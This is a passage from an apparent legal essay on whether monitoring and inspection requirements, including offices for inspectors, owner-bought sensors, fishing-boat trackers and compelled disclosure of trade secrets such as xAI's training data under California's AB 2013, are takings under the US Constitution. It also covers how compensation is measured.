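The right to walk around these sites is a fairly ordinary access condition, although inspectors use it much more often than most such rights. The offices are harder to justify because a room reserved for officials looks like a permanent physical occupation under *Loretto*. In that case, Justice Marshall rejected an argument that would have let the government claim a landlord's apartments as offices. If no licence were involved, a law requiring an ordinary company to give officials a free room would very probably be a per se taking.

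The nuclear rule may be valid as a condition of the licence. Roberts wrote about conditions that require "a right of access", a phrase that does not obviously cover providing a room. But the test he applied came from cases about land itself, and in *Dolan* the city could have required the owner to give up some of her land if it had shown that the demand matched her project's impact. A reactor creates a danger that justifies constant inspection, the inspectors need a place to work, and 250 square feet is a tiny part of the site.

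A plant operator's best objection is that the government could pay rent for the inspectors' office. The government could answer that the plant creates the need for the inspectors, and that applicants may have to bear the full costs of their projects, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Koontz*. That probably justifies requiring one office, but it would not justify requiring space for the Commission's regional headquarters.

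Slaughterhouses have a somewhat better argument than nuclear plants, because selling meat is more like selling raisins than like running a reactor. But contaminated meat can make many people ill, and officials have to examine the animals at the slaughterhouse. A court would probably uphold the office requirement for the same reasons as at a nuclear plant. The requirement would be harder to defend if the department used the rooms for work unrelated to the slaughterhouse.

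Fishing observers, who record the catch so that regulators can manage fish stocks, need even more from the owner because they may live on the boat for a whole trip. Federal law allows regulators to require an observer on board unless the vessel's quarters are so inadequate or unsafe that they would put the observer at risk. This exception helps keep the requirement proportionate, since a spare bunk is a much greater burden on a small boat than an office is on a power station.

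The permit is also easier to describe as a benefit, because the boat's owner does not own wild fish before catching them. In *Horne*, Roberts used this point to distinguish a 1929 case in which Maryland had required oyster packers to hand over a tenth of their shells or pay what the shells were worth. He explained that the state owned the oysters in its waters, whereas the Hornes owned their raisins.

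Boat owners have challenged observer programmes on grounds other than takings. In *Balelo v. Baldrige* (1984), the Ninth Circuit held that requiring observers on tuna boats did not violate the Fourth Amendment. The herring boat owners in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) objected to paying for observers, at a cost that regulators estimated could reach $710 a day. In that case the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, but it did not decide whether the payments were a taking.

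## What if the owner must buy and run the monitoring device?

A law that makes owners buy and run a monitoring device is probably not a per se taking. *Loretto*, the case about cable equipment on a landlord's roof, covers occupation by someone other than the owner, and an owner who installs her own equipment is still the only occupant. A court would normally apply the *Penn Central* balancing test instead. The answer is less certain when the law leaves the owner almost no control over the device.

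### Mailboxes, smoke detectors and footnote 19

The defendants in *Loretto* warned that a strict rule would severely weaken the government's power to regulate rented housing. Justice Marshall, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court majority, disagreed. He wrote that the Court had long let states regulate landlords without paying for every loss, and he cited decisions upholding fire regulations, rent control and a mortgage moratorium. None of those laws had authorised a third party to occupy the landlord's building permanently. States could still require landlords to provide equipment such as mailboxes, smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in common areas. As long as no third party occupies part of the building, courts will use a balancing test to decide whether such a requirement is a taking.

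The majority did not need this passage to decide the case, because the cable belonged to the cable company. But Marshall was explaining how far his own rule extended, so a lower court would need a good reason to depart from it. An owner could still win by showing under the balancing test that a requirement goes too far.

In footnote 19, Marshall explained why ownership matters. A law requiring landlords to provide cable themselves whenever a tenant wanted it "might present a different question", he wrote, because the landlord would own the installation. She would have rights over where it went and how it was used, and possibly over its disposal. She could choose the least ugly or disruptive way to comply. If she wanted to repair or rebuild the part of the roof where it was installed, she could move the cable without getting a cable company's cooperation.

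Loretto had none of this control. She lived in the building and testified that the cable was ugly. New York's law did let landlords claim for any damage and set reasonable conditions to protect a building's appearance, but Marshall thought these protections were limited. Even if they worked, the landlord would still have the inconvenience of starting repairs.

The same differences would matter at the solvent plant described earlier. If the company has to buy a $50,000 sensor, it can compare the approved models and mount the one it chooses where a forklift won't hit it. Its own electrician can move the sensor when the company replaces a vat. If the legislature repeals the requirement, the company can sell the sensor or throw it away. If the state owned the sensor, the company would have to ask permission to move it and could never sell it.

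Marshall also warned that, on the cable company's theory, the government could make landlords give up much of a building to vending and washing machines, with all the profits going to the machines' owners. He plainly thought this would be a taking. A law requiring a landlord to buy washing machines for her tenants might use just as much space and cost her more. But no third party would occupy the building, so under the passage on smoke detectors, a court would use the balancing test.

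### Is ownership only a formality?

A monitoring law may leave the owner with far less control than Marshall imagined. Suppose the state approves only one model of sensor, dictates its exact position, forbids the company to switch it off, and requires every reading to go straight to a government office. The company owns the sensor but can decide almost nothing about it. It could fairly argue that the sensor is in effect the state's, installed in the plant at the company's expense.

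Justice Blackmun made a similar argument in his U.S. Supreme Court dissent in *Loretto* when he compared the cable, which cost the landlord nothing, with the mailboxes that landlords had to buy. The dissenters thought it "incidental" that the cable company owned the cable. Blackmun also quoted an earlier justice's objection to letting "technicalities of form" dictate "consequences of substance".

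This is a good criticism of the distinction as a measure of hardship, but a less persuasive reason to treat owner-bought devices as occupations. Marshall wrote that an owner would have full authority over the installation "except only as government specifically limited that authority", so he expected the government to regulate equipment that landlords owned. A smoke detector law can sensibly specify where the detectors go and forbid the landlord to disconnect them. If such limits made a detector an occupation by someone else, the passage on smoke detectors would have little effect.

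Ownership also matters when the law changes. If the state repeals its sensor requirement, the company can remove the sensor immediately. Nobody else has a right to keep equipment there or to come in and service it. In *Hendler*, by contrast, the government kept its wells in the ground for years and repeatedly drove vehicles onto the land to reach them.

The company may have so little control over the device, though, that a court should not treat it as the owner just because the statute does. Marshall himself wrote that the government's power to redefine property rights is not unlimited. Suppose the company must buy its sensor from a state contractor, only the contractor may open or move it, and the company must hand it over when the programme ends. The company would have paid for the sensor without gaining any of the rights in footnote 19, and the duty to hand it over would resemble the raisin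 reserve in *Horne*. How much control a company must lose before a court should disregard the statute's label is uncertain, because footnote 19 concerned a law that New York had not passed.

The strongest objection to comparing a monitoring device with a smoke detector is that a smoke detector warns the people inside the building, while a monitoring device reports on them to the government. This difference is serious, but it has little to do with who occupies the wall. Loretto's lawyer argued that a signal can occupy a building, but that argument doesn't help the owner much here, because this device sends data out and nothing enters the property.

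The owner also keeps the original readings after sending a copy, whereas the Hornes would have lost their raisins. An owner who objects to the reporting probably has a better claim under the Fourth Amendment, or a separate takings claim if the government discloses a trade secret.

*Richards v. Newsom*, the gun shop case described earlier, supports this view of owner-bought equipment, because the dealers had to install the cameras themselves and lost their takings claim. Owners of a device that reports continuously to an agency would have a stronger privacy argument than the dealers had, but the government still would not possess the device.

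### Trackers on charter boats

Charter-boat owners in the Gulf of Mexico tried to argue that a device they had to buy was a per se taking. In July 2020, the National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal agency that regulates sea fishing, adopted a rule for boats that take paying customers fishing. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, operators had to buy a GPS device, permanently attach it to the boat, maintain it, and give fisheries officials and the Coast Guard access to its data.

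According to Judge Elrod (2023) in the later appeal, *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce*, the device had to report the boat's position at least once an hour, every day of the year, even when the captain was using the boat for pleasure. There were limited exceptions for boats in port or out of the water. Owners also had to declare each trip before leaving and report their catch afterwards.

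The agency estimated that a charter boat's tracker would cost $3,000 to install and $40 to $75 a month to run. The owners' net income was roughly $26,000 a year, so the first year of tracking would cost them about 13 to 15 per cent of it.

The owners sued in August 2020, and the court let them proceed as a class. They argued that the rule was an unlawful search and that the agency had no power to make them buy the equipment. Late in the case, they also argued that putting the device on their boats was a taking.

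The district court never decided whether requiring the tracker was a taking. According to Midpage's summary of the February 2022 ruling, the owners' complaint did not include a takings claim. Their only Fifth Amendment claim was for due process, and they later abandoned it. The judge refused to let them add a takings claim at summary judgment, the stage at which a court can decide a case without a trial. The government won on every issue, but the ruling is not authority for the view that requiring a tracker is not a taking.

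The government had also argued that a takings claim would fail on the merits. It said that nobody had forced the owners to apply for a permit, which they needed only to take customers fishing for federally managed species, and that the owners had no property right in the fish. The owners replied that the permit made them give up their right to compensation.

Both arguments assume that a demand for the tracker would be a taking if there were no permit. If it would not be, the owners are not giving up a right to compensation, and a court need not ask whether the permit condition satisfies nexus and proportionality. The first question is therefore who owns the device. The words "permanently affix" suggest a permanent occupation like the one in *Loretto*, and after *Horne* a boat has the same protection as land against physical takings. But permanence is not enough, because the mailboxes that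 *Loretto* allows states to require of landlords are usually permanent too. The charter-boat owners would own their trackers, so a court following *Loretto* would probably have rejected a per se claim and left them with the balancing test.

The district court considered whether the agency could make owners pay for the equipment. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Record Excerpts* (2022), which the owners' lawyers filed on appeal, reproduce the opinion. Federal fisheries law lets the agency require equipment on boats, including devices that help enforce the law, and the judge reasoned that this power includes the power to make the industry bear the cost. She relied partly on earlier decisions that let the agency make fishing businesses pay for human monitors on their boats.

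The owners compared the compulsory purchase to a fee, because the same law limits the fees the agency may charge. The judge disagreed because the owners would buy the trackers from private dealers and pay nothing to the agency. She was interpreting a statute, but her distinction is similar to the one in *Loretto*. The owners lose money under the rule, but the government receives neither the money nor the device.

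### Why the Fifth Circuit set the rule aside

The Fifth Circuit reversed the decision in February 2023 without discussing takings. It ruled mainly that the fisheries law did not authorise the tracking requirement. Judge Elrod was willing to assume that a tracker was "equipment", but she did not think the government had shown that it helped to enforce the law. The data would show where a boat was, but not what the crew had caught or what gear they had used. Owners already had to report when they left and when they expected to return, and at oral argument the government's lawyer could not name any inaccurate report.

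The government also relied on its general power to adopt "necessary and appropriate" conservation measures. Elrod read those words as requiring a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. She counted both the money and the loss of privacy as costs, and found almost no benefit, because the trackers would duplicate information the agency already had.

The court found two further faults with the tracking requirement. Several members of the public had objected that it violated their Fourth Amendment right to privacy, and the court held that the agency's only answer, that it would keep the data confidential, did not address this objection. The court also held that the agency had not rationally weighed the costs and benefits. Chief Judge Richman agreed that the rule was unlawful but did not join the parts of the opinion about costs and benefits, so only two of the three judges supported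 that reasoning.

A separate part of the rule made owners report business details such as fuel costs and charter fees. The court rejected that part because the agency's proposal had not given fair notice of the requirement.

Elrod wrote that the tracking requirement "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment", but the court did not decide the point. The district court had treated fishing as a closely regulated industry, which would allow warrantless inspections under the conditions in *Burger*. Elrod thought the district court should have considered charter fishing separately. Charter boats account for about 0.2 per cent of annual fishing in the Gulf, and the government had no evidence that officials had historically searched them without warrants. She concluded that charter fishing was not closely regulated.

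After the ruling, the agency, also known as NOAA Fisheries, announced that the Gulf reporting programme was no longer in effect. The ruling did not affect the separate Atlantic programme.

The owners got a better result than a takings claim would normally have given them, because they no longer had to carry the trackers. Similarly, the telephone companies in *Bell Atlantic* defeated an order to make room for competitors' equipment because the agency lacked clear authority for it. Owners of other kinds of property may want to make the same argument first, but its success depends heavily on the statute and the evidence. An agency that could point to a hundred false trip reports would have a much better case for trackers, and Congress could authorise them expressly.

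### Trackers that the state supplies

Maine also required tracking devices on lobster boats, but it supplied them itself. The First Circuit upheld the requirement in *Thompson v. Wilson* in November 2025. Like the district court in the charter-boat case, it relied on the *Burger* exception for closely regulated industries. The challengers then petitioned the Supreme Court (No. 25-1105). The Cato Institute wrote the brief on government trespass described earlier for that petition.

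The two appeals courts reached different results, but their decisions do not directly conflict. In the charter-boat case, Elrod doubted that even commercial fishing was closely regulated, but she left the question open because charter boats are a different business. A court could consistently hold that lobster-boat owners, who sell their catch, should expect government monitoring, while a captain who takes tourists out for the day should not.

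A takings claim depends more on who owns the tracker than on who supplied it. If a state lends a fisherman a tracker that it still owns, the state's equipment is attached to his boat against his will, as the cable was attached to Loretto's roof. He would have a plausible per se claim even though the tracker cost him nothing. The state would have to argue that the tracker was a valid condition of his fishing licence or that the exception for lawful searches covers equipment left on the boat. The licence argument seems safer because he does not own the fish until he catches them and the tracker takes up little room on the boat.

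If the state gives a fishing boat's owner the tracker outright, he owns it, and the case is much closer to that of the smoke detector. The state's payment should make no difference, provided he can choose where to mount the tracker, replace it with another approved model and keep it if he gives up fishing. A legislature that wants to spare small businesses the cost of monitoring can therefore give them the devices or reimburse them for buying their own, without putting government property on their premises.

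## When does a rule that takes nothing physically still go too far?

A rule that takes nothing physically seldom goes too far unless it destroys most of the property's value. A company that must buy and run its own monitoring device usually has to rely on the *Penn Central* test, and courts applying that test tend to side with the government. Companies have a better chance when an inspection or device reveals a trade secret and the government publishes it, because publication can destroy the secret.

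### The tower over Grand Central

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978). Under New York's landmarks law, the owner of a designated historic building could not change its exterior without permission from a city commission. The commission designated Grand Central Terminal, a railway station in Manhattan, in 1967. The next year its owner, Penn Central, leased the space above it to a developer who planned an office building of about 50 storeys and promised at least $3 million a year in rent once the building was complete.

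The commission rejected one design that put the tower on top of the station and another that would have torn down part of its facade. Penn Central sued, arguing that the city had taken its property. Many other cities had similar laws, and Environmental Law Reporter's *Historic Preservation and the Takings Issue* (1978) describes preservationists and planners as waiting anxiously for the decision.

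The Court ruled for the city 6–3. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, admitted that the Court had never found a set formula for such cases. He asked how much the law had cost Penn Central, how much it had upset the expectations behind the company's investment, and what kind of action the city had taken. Penn Central could go on running the station as it had for 65 years, and it did not dispute that it could earn a reasonable return. The commission had not ruled out a smaller addition. The city also let the company transfer its unused building rights to nearby sites, which made up for some of the loss.

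Penn Central argued that the law had taken all of its airspace, even if the station below was untouched. Brennan considered the whole site rather than treating the airspace as separate property, and Penn Central still had a valuable station there.

Justice Rehnquist dissented because the city had singled out about 400 buildings from more than a million. He asked whether the city's taxpayers should share the cost of preserving landmarks or the city could impose that cost "entirely on the owners of the individual properties" (quoted in Princeton University's *Penn Central Trans. Co. v. New York City*). This objection has some force against landmark laws but is much weaker against an inspection law that covers every plant in an industry.

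### How much value has the owner lost?

Courts usually measure economic impact as a share of the property's value:

Loss = (value before − value after) ÷ value before

"Value before" is what the property would be worth today without the rule, so a general fall in the market does not count.

The result depends heavily on which property the court counts when it measures the loss in value. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), four siblings owned two adjoining lots on the St. Croix River. They wanted to sell one, Lot E, but local rules barred them from selling or developing the lots separately because each had too little buildable land. An appraisal valued the two lots at $698,300 combined under the rules and $771,000 as two separate building plots, a loss of about 9 per cent. If Lot E counted alone, its value would have fallen from about $398,000 to $40,000, a loss of about 90 per cent.

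The Supreme Court voted five to three to treat the lots as one property and found no taking. Justice Kennedy told courts to consider how state and local law treats the land, its physical characteristics, and whether restricting one part makes the rest more valuable. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, would normally have used the boundaries set by state property law. He worried that the majority's approach let the government's reasons for the rule influence how courts define the property, as well as the later balancing of interests.

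Under either approach, the owner of the solvent plant described earlier could not treat the patch of wall behind a sensor it owns as a separate property that the law had taken completely. A court would probably consider the whole plant. In *Loretto*, by contrast, a few inches of roof were enough for a taking because somebody else occupied them.

Courts have not fixed a percentage at which a loss becomes a taking. In *Penn Central*, Brennan cited decisions upholding a zoning law despite a 75 per cent loss and a ban on brickmaking despite one of 87.5 per cent. In 1993, the Supreme Court found no taking where a pension law cost a company 46 per cent of its shareholders' equity.

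Owners have occasionally won with losses in the same range. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), the Federal Circuit upheld compensation for turkey farmers who lost 77 per cent of their flock's value because of a quarantine. In *Florida Rock Industries v. United States* (1999), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims found a taking where the refusal of a mining permit had reduced the land's value by about 73 per cent. But the Ninth Circuit wrote in 2018 that it knew of no court that had found a taking for a loss of less than half. The percentage therefore works mainly as a threshold. An owner who has lost 10 per cent will almost certainly fail, but even one who has lost 80 per cent needs support under the other two factors.

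### Expectations and the kind of action

An expectation has to be reasonable to count, and existing regulation is the main evidence of what was reasonable. Somebody who buys a chemical plant knows that the state already regulates such plants, and has probably paid a price that reflects this, so new rules on the same subject should not greatly surprise the buyer.

This reasoning would go too far if it barred owners from challenging any rule older than their purchase. The Supreme Court rejected such a bar in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) because it would put "an expiration date on the Takings Clause". Existing rules therefore weaken an owner's claim without necessarily defeating it, but how much they weaken it is unclear. In the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), a tobacco case discussed below, Judge Torruella complained that courts had struggled to define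 reasonable expectations and called the subject a "quagmire".

The third factor is the character of the government's action. Brennan wrote that courts may find a taking "more readily" when the interference resembles a physical invasion than when a public programme adjusts the benefits and burdens of economic life. Since *Cedar Point*, many physical invasions have been per se takings, so owners need this factor less often. It still matters when an intrusion falls outside the strict rules. For example, a court might decide that a sensor belongs to the company, even though state technicians seal it and control its position. There would then be no per se taking, but the company could still argue that so much state control resembles an occupation.

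The character of the government's action can also decide a case where nobody has entered the property. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), Congress had stopped owners of very small shares in Native American land from leaving them to their heirs. The Supreme Court called this "extraordinary" and found a taking, although it accepted that Congress was trying to solve a serious problem. Requiring a factory to keep a gas meter is routine regulation by comparison.

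### A $500 million plant

Suppose the solvent plant would be worth $500 million without a new law that makes the company spend $3 million a year, indefinitely, on inspection fees and monitoring equipment that it owns. Assume also that the company cannot recover any of this cost through higher prices or lower taxes, and that buyers of such plants expect a return of 8 per cent a year.

A buyer would pay less for the plant because of the cost. At 8 per cent, the reduction is the sum that would produce $3 million a year:

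$3 million ÷ 0.08 = $37.5 million

The plant is now worth $462.5 million, a loss of $37.5 million, or 7.5 per cent of its earlier $500 million value. Dividing the $3 million annual cost by $500 million would understate the loss at 0.6 per cent, because it counts only one year of a continuing cost.

The estimated loss depends on the return buyers expect. At 5 per cent the loss is $60 million, or 12 per cent of the plant's value, and at 10 per cent it is $30 million, or 6 per cent. None of these losses is close to half the plant's value. With an 8 per cent return, the law would have to cost $20 million a year to halve the plant's value.

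The other factors do not help the company much either. It makes a dangerous product in an industry that the state already regulates, so it should have expected some monitoring. The law applies to every solvent plant, protects workers and neighbours, and does not give anyone else possession of the company's property. The claim would probably fail. Any access right or government-owned device in the same law would still raise a separate per se claim.

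Some judges might reject the company's claim before calculating anything. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), Congress had required a former coal company to pay for retired miners' health care. Four justices thought this was a taking, but the other five thought the Takings Clause did not apply to a duty to pay money that was not tied to particular property. The solvent company could answer that its costs come from equipment in a specific plant. That answer is reasonable for the sensors but weaker for an annual inspection fee.

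The owner of a smaller plant would have a better claim. If a plant worth $20 million faced the same $3 million a year, the cost over time would exceed the plant's value and the owner would close it. If the owner could then sell the land and vats for $8 million, the loss would be 60 per cent. That is high enough for a court to take the claim seriously, although many owners with larger losses have failed in court. A legislature could reduce the risk of a successful claim by charging small plants less or inspecting them less often.

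### When nothing is left

An owner can avoid the balancing test if a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land. In 1986, David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina to build houses on. In 1988 the state banned permanent homes on that part of the shore, and a trial court found that the lots had become worthless. In *Lucas*, the Supreme Court held that such a total loss is a taking unless a background restriction, such as nuisance law, already prohibited the use.

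The rule applies only when the loss of value is total. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, accepted that an owner who loses 95 per cent of a property's value might get nothing while an owner who loses everything gets full compensation. In *Palazzolo*, the owner claimed that his land would have been worth about $3.15 million if he could have developed it, but he could still build a house on a part worth $200,000. The Court held that this loss of about 94 per cent was not total. Monitoring laws will very rarely meet this standard, because they are normally written for businesses that will keep operating, and even the small plant in the example could sell its land.

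The rule probably covers only land. Scalia wrote that owners of personal property should know that new regulation might make their property worthless, because states have traditionally had a high degree of control over commercial dealings. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court had already found no taking when a federal law banned the sale of objects containing eagle feathers, including those acquired lawfully. The owners could keep the objects but lost nearly all of their market value.

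*Horne* strengthened the protection of personal property against physical takings, but the Court repeated Scalia's distinction between land and personal property when discussing regulations. The Fourth Circuit relied on that distinction in 2020 when it upheld Maryland's ban on devices that make rifles fire faster. If a new rule made a company's monitoring equipment or machinery worthless, the company would therefore probably have to use the *Penn Central* test.

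Trade secrets do not fit this distinction well. A person barred from selling an eagle feather still has the feather, but a company loses its trade secret when the formula appears on a public website.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, is the main authority on what the government may do with a company's secrets. Federal law required Monsanto, which invented and sold pesticides, to register each one and submit test data, first to the Department of Agriculture and later to the EPA. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. The data would have been useful to competitors, and Monsanto guarded them carefully.

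The EPA could consult the data when a competitor applied to register a similar pesticide, which would save the competitor from repeating the tests. It could also disclose much of the data to members of the public. Monsanto argued that both uses took its property.

Justice Blackmun first had to decide whether the data were property. Missouri law defined a trade secret as information that a business used to gain an advantage over competitors who did not know it. Blackmun pointed out that an owner can sell a trade secret or place it in a trust, and that it passes to the trustee when the owner goes bankrupt. He concluded that the Takings Clause protected Monsanto's data to the extent that they were trade secrets under state law.

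He then turned to the *Penn Central* factors and found that expectations were so important that they settled the question for the data. What Monsanto could expect depended on the law in force when it submitted them:

| Date of submission | What the pesticide law provided | Was later use or disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | It did not address disclosure of health and safety data | No |
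| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not disclose trade secrets, or use them for a competitor without consent | Yes, if it broke this guarantee and Monsanto did not receive adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could disclose most health and safety data, and use data for competitors after a period of protection | No |

For the earliest period, Monsanto relied on a separate law that made it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority. Blackmun did not think this law was a promise of secrecy, because Congress might later authorise disclosure. Pesticides had long caused public concern, so the company should have foreseen this. Justice O'Connor did not join this part of the opinion.

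Between 1972 and 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and explicitly guaranteed that the data would stay confidential. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government could not later break that guarantee without paying for the loss. It did not matter that Monsanto could still use its data, because their value as a secret depended on competitors not having them.

When Monsanto submitted data after 1978, it knew that the EPA might disclose them. Blackmun reasoned that a company that knows the conditions and submits its data "in exchange for the economic advantages of a registration" has not suffered a taking, as long as the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. The submission was voluntary only in a limited sense, because Monsanto could not sell a pesticide in the United States without registering it. *Horne* has since limited this reasoning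 to benefits more special than permission to sell ordinary goods, as explained in the discussion of licences.

A promise of secrecy therefore increases what the government may have to pay if it later discloses the data. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, suggests that a legislature can reduce this risk by refusing to promise secrecy when it requires data as a condition of a licence. He adds that scholars disagree about whether this is enough, because some think that requiring the data on those terms would be an unconstitutional condition on the licence. Refusing secrecy may also leave the regulator with less information, since a company that expects publication has good reason to write down as little as possible.

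### Tobacco recipes in Massachusetts

*Monsanto* concerned data the company had already submitted. *Philip Morris* raised the harder question of whether a state can force a company to hand over secrets without promising to keep them confidential.

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the added ingredients of every brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish the information if there was a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that doing so "could reduce risks to public health" and if the attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. Regulations gave companies 60 days' notice, during which they could sue, change the recipe or withdraw the product.

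The companies said the lists were trade secrets, and the state did not dispute this on appeal. Only a few people in each company knew a whole formula, and suppliers disguised their packages. Competitors had worked out the chemical composition of one another's products but could not recreate them. A list of ingredients in order of quantity would have made doing so much easier.

Three First Circuit judges reheard the case and ruled 2–1 for the companies, but the two in the majority gave different reasons.

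Judge Torruella applied all three *Penn Central* factors. The companies had a reasonable expectation of secrecy because Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets. They could also lose a great deal, since brands such as Marlboro were worth billions of dollars. These two factors might not have been enough to make the law a taking, but he thought its character did. It would destroy the secrets completely whenever publication "could" help public health, and he doubted that publishing whole recipes would help much. A dangerous ingredient might be buried in a long list, and Minnesota already required companies to disclose a few harmful ones.

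An older Supreme Court decision supported the state. In *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), a case about syrup, the Court said that manufacturers have no constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers "fair information" about them. Torruella replied that fair information need not include every ingredient. He also noted that the syrup's formula was already on its label, so the parties had not properly argued the question of secrecy.

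Judge Selya thought that under *Monsanto*, the government takes property when it reveals a secret that a company reasonably expected to stay secret, and the court need not weigh the public benefit. He would also have considered extending per se rules to trade secrets, because their value, like that of land, depends on keeping others out. Torruella objected that this could endanger many federal laws, including one that lets the EPA disclose confidential information about chemicals to prevent an unreasonable risk to health. Selya answered that such laws give companies notice before they submit anything.

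Judge Lipez dissented. He agreed that publishing a whole recipe would almost certainly be a taking, but noted that the companies had challenged the law before the state published anything. The state might disclose only the presence of a few harmful ingredients, which would harm the companies much less and would probably be constitutional. In his view, the regulations kept the lists confidential while a company challenged a proposed disclosure, so submitting them would not destroy any secret.

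Torruella and Selya agreed that the law also put an unconstitutional condition on doing business in Massachusetts. Torruella reasoned that the right to sell a legal product was more like the right to build on one's own land than like a pesticide registration. Thirteen years later, Chief Justice Roberts took a similar view of the right to sell raisins.

The decision is a warning to legislatures, but it binds only federal courts in the First Circuit, and no single theory of the taking had two votes. Musser writes that it is the only case in which a court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The judges could forbid enforcement partly because Massachusetts had not objected to that remedy. Torruella's doubts about the law's benefits would carry less weight today, because the Supreme Court held in *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005) that whether a regulation substantially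 advances its purpose is not a test for a taking. Lipez's narrower approach seems the most useful for future laws, because disclosing three harmful ingredients affects a company very differently from disclosing a complete recipe.

### xAI's training data

The same argument has now come up in AI regulation. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to Musser, the summary includes the sources and owners of the datasets, how the developer collected the data, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information.

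Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law during the lawsuit, and argued that the law took its trade secrets. It also made free speech and due process claims.

On 4 March 2026, a federal district court denied xAI an injunction against California's AI training-data transparency law. xAI could bring the case because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). For its takings claim, however, the company had to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret. The court accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found xAI's pleading too general and abstract (quoted in Chambers,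 *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes a similar criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

The ruling leaves open the possibility that publishing training data could be a taking. The court found the claim unlikely to succeed "as pled". xAI might do better by identifying a particular dataset, explaining how it keeps the dataset secret and showing what a competitor could learn from the summary. It could ask the court to keep that evidence confidential.

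AB 2013 differs from the Massachusetts law in how much detail it requires. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, defend AB 2013 by comparing it to an ingredient label. That comparison somewhat weakens their defense, because tobacco companies won a case about ingredient lists. Their stronger argument is that AB 2013 requires only a general description. A statement that a model was trained on public websites and licensed books reveals much less than a ranked list of every ingredient in a cigarette.

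xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) gives the case number as 26-1591 and dates the company's opening brief to 15 May 2026. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

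Even a clear win for California might clarify little about takings. Whitmer and Rashkovich say the appeal relies on the First Amendment "among other things", so the judges may focus mostly on free speech. They could also agree with the district court that xAI has not yet identified a secret, without deciding what would happen if it did.

### Showing an inspector and telling the public

Most inspection laws do not require publication, which makes them much easier to defend. A trade secret remains protected when its owner shares it with someone who has a duty to keep it confidential. Texas, for example, required tobacco companies to report ingredients by brand but prohibited the state from publishing trade secrets. The companies that sued Massachusetts complied with the Texas law and never challenged it.

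The solvent company would therefore have a weak claim that a confidential inspection took its formula, even if the inspector learned all of it. It might still challenge the inspector's right to enter, but that claim concerns the plant rather than the formula. The same distinction would matter if an auditor examined an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

Confidentiality rules have to cover use as well as publication. In *Monsanto*, the EPA could commit a taking by using protected data to approve a competitor's product, even if it published nothing. An inspector who privately used the solvent company's formula to help a rival improve its process would cause the same kind of loss. An inspection law should therefore state who may see the information and what they may use it for.

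A law that requires information without addressing confidentiality is riskier for both the company and the regulator. The company may lose its secret by giving it to an agency that has no duty to protect it. If the company complies without objecting, a court may decide, as in *Monsanto*, that it knew the terms and has no claim. Companies therefore have reason to sue before they hand anything over, as the tobacco companies did, and the regulator may then wait years for its data.

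Regulators can often publish what the public needs to know without revealing a trade secret. Suppose the sensor in the solvent plant records temperature and vapour every minute, and an expert could use the readings to work out how the company makes its product. The state could announce that vapour exceeded the legal limit on nine days in March and keep the readings confidential. If it posted all the readings online, the company would have a much stronger takings claim, even though the company owned the sensor and nobody had entered the plant.

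## If there is a taking, what is owed and how is it claimed?

A government that takes property owes the owner the market value of what the owner lost. For monitoring equipment, this is often a small sum. The largest award known to have survived an appeal among *Loretto*, *Hendler*, *Otay Mesa* and *Waverley View* was $455,520, before interest. Where the owner must claim the money depends on whether the United States, a state or a local government took the property.

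### The owner's loss

In its 2015 *Otay Mesa* decision, the Federal Circuit repeated the long-standing rule that compensation depends on the owner's actual loss, not the government's gain. The owner must prove that loss with reasonable certainty, which the court described as more than a guess but less than exactness.

Suppose the state's sensor at the solvent plant produces readings that would have cost the state $2 million to collect another way. The company can claim the value of the wall space the sensor occupies, plus any loss in value the sensor causes to the rest of the plant (called severance damages), but not the $2 million.

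Courts usually value a permanent taking by comparing the property's value before and after. For a temporary taking, they usually award a fair rent. If the sensor and the clear space around it occupy 20 square feet for two years, and such space rents for $15 per square foot a year, the rent comes to $600. The company would lose much more if the sensor took the place of a planned vat, but federal law generally excludes lost profits and similar business losses because the government pays only for the property it takes.

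The owner's loss can also be zero, as in *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the case about interest on clients' deposits. Allen Brown had $90,521.29 in a pooled account for two days while he bought some property. He estimated the interest at $4.96 but did not claim that he would have received it without the state's programme. Five justices concluded that he had lost nothing. Justice Scalia, writing for the other four, thought the state should pay the market value of what it took, because the account had earned interest and the state's foundation had received it.

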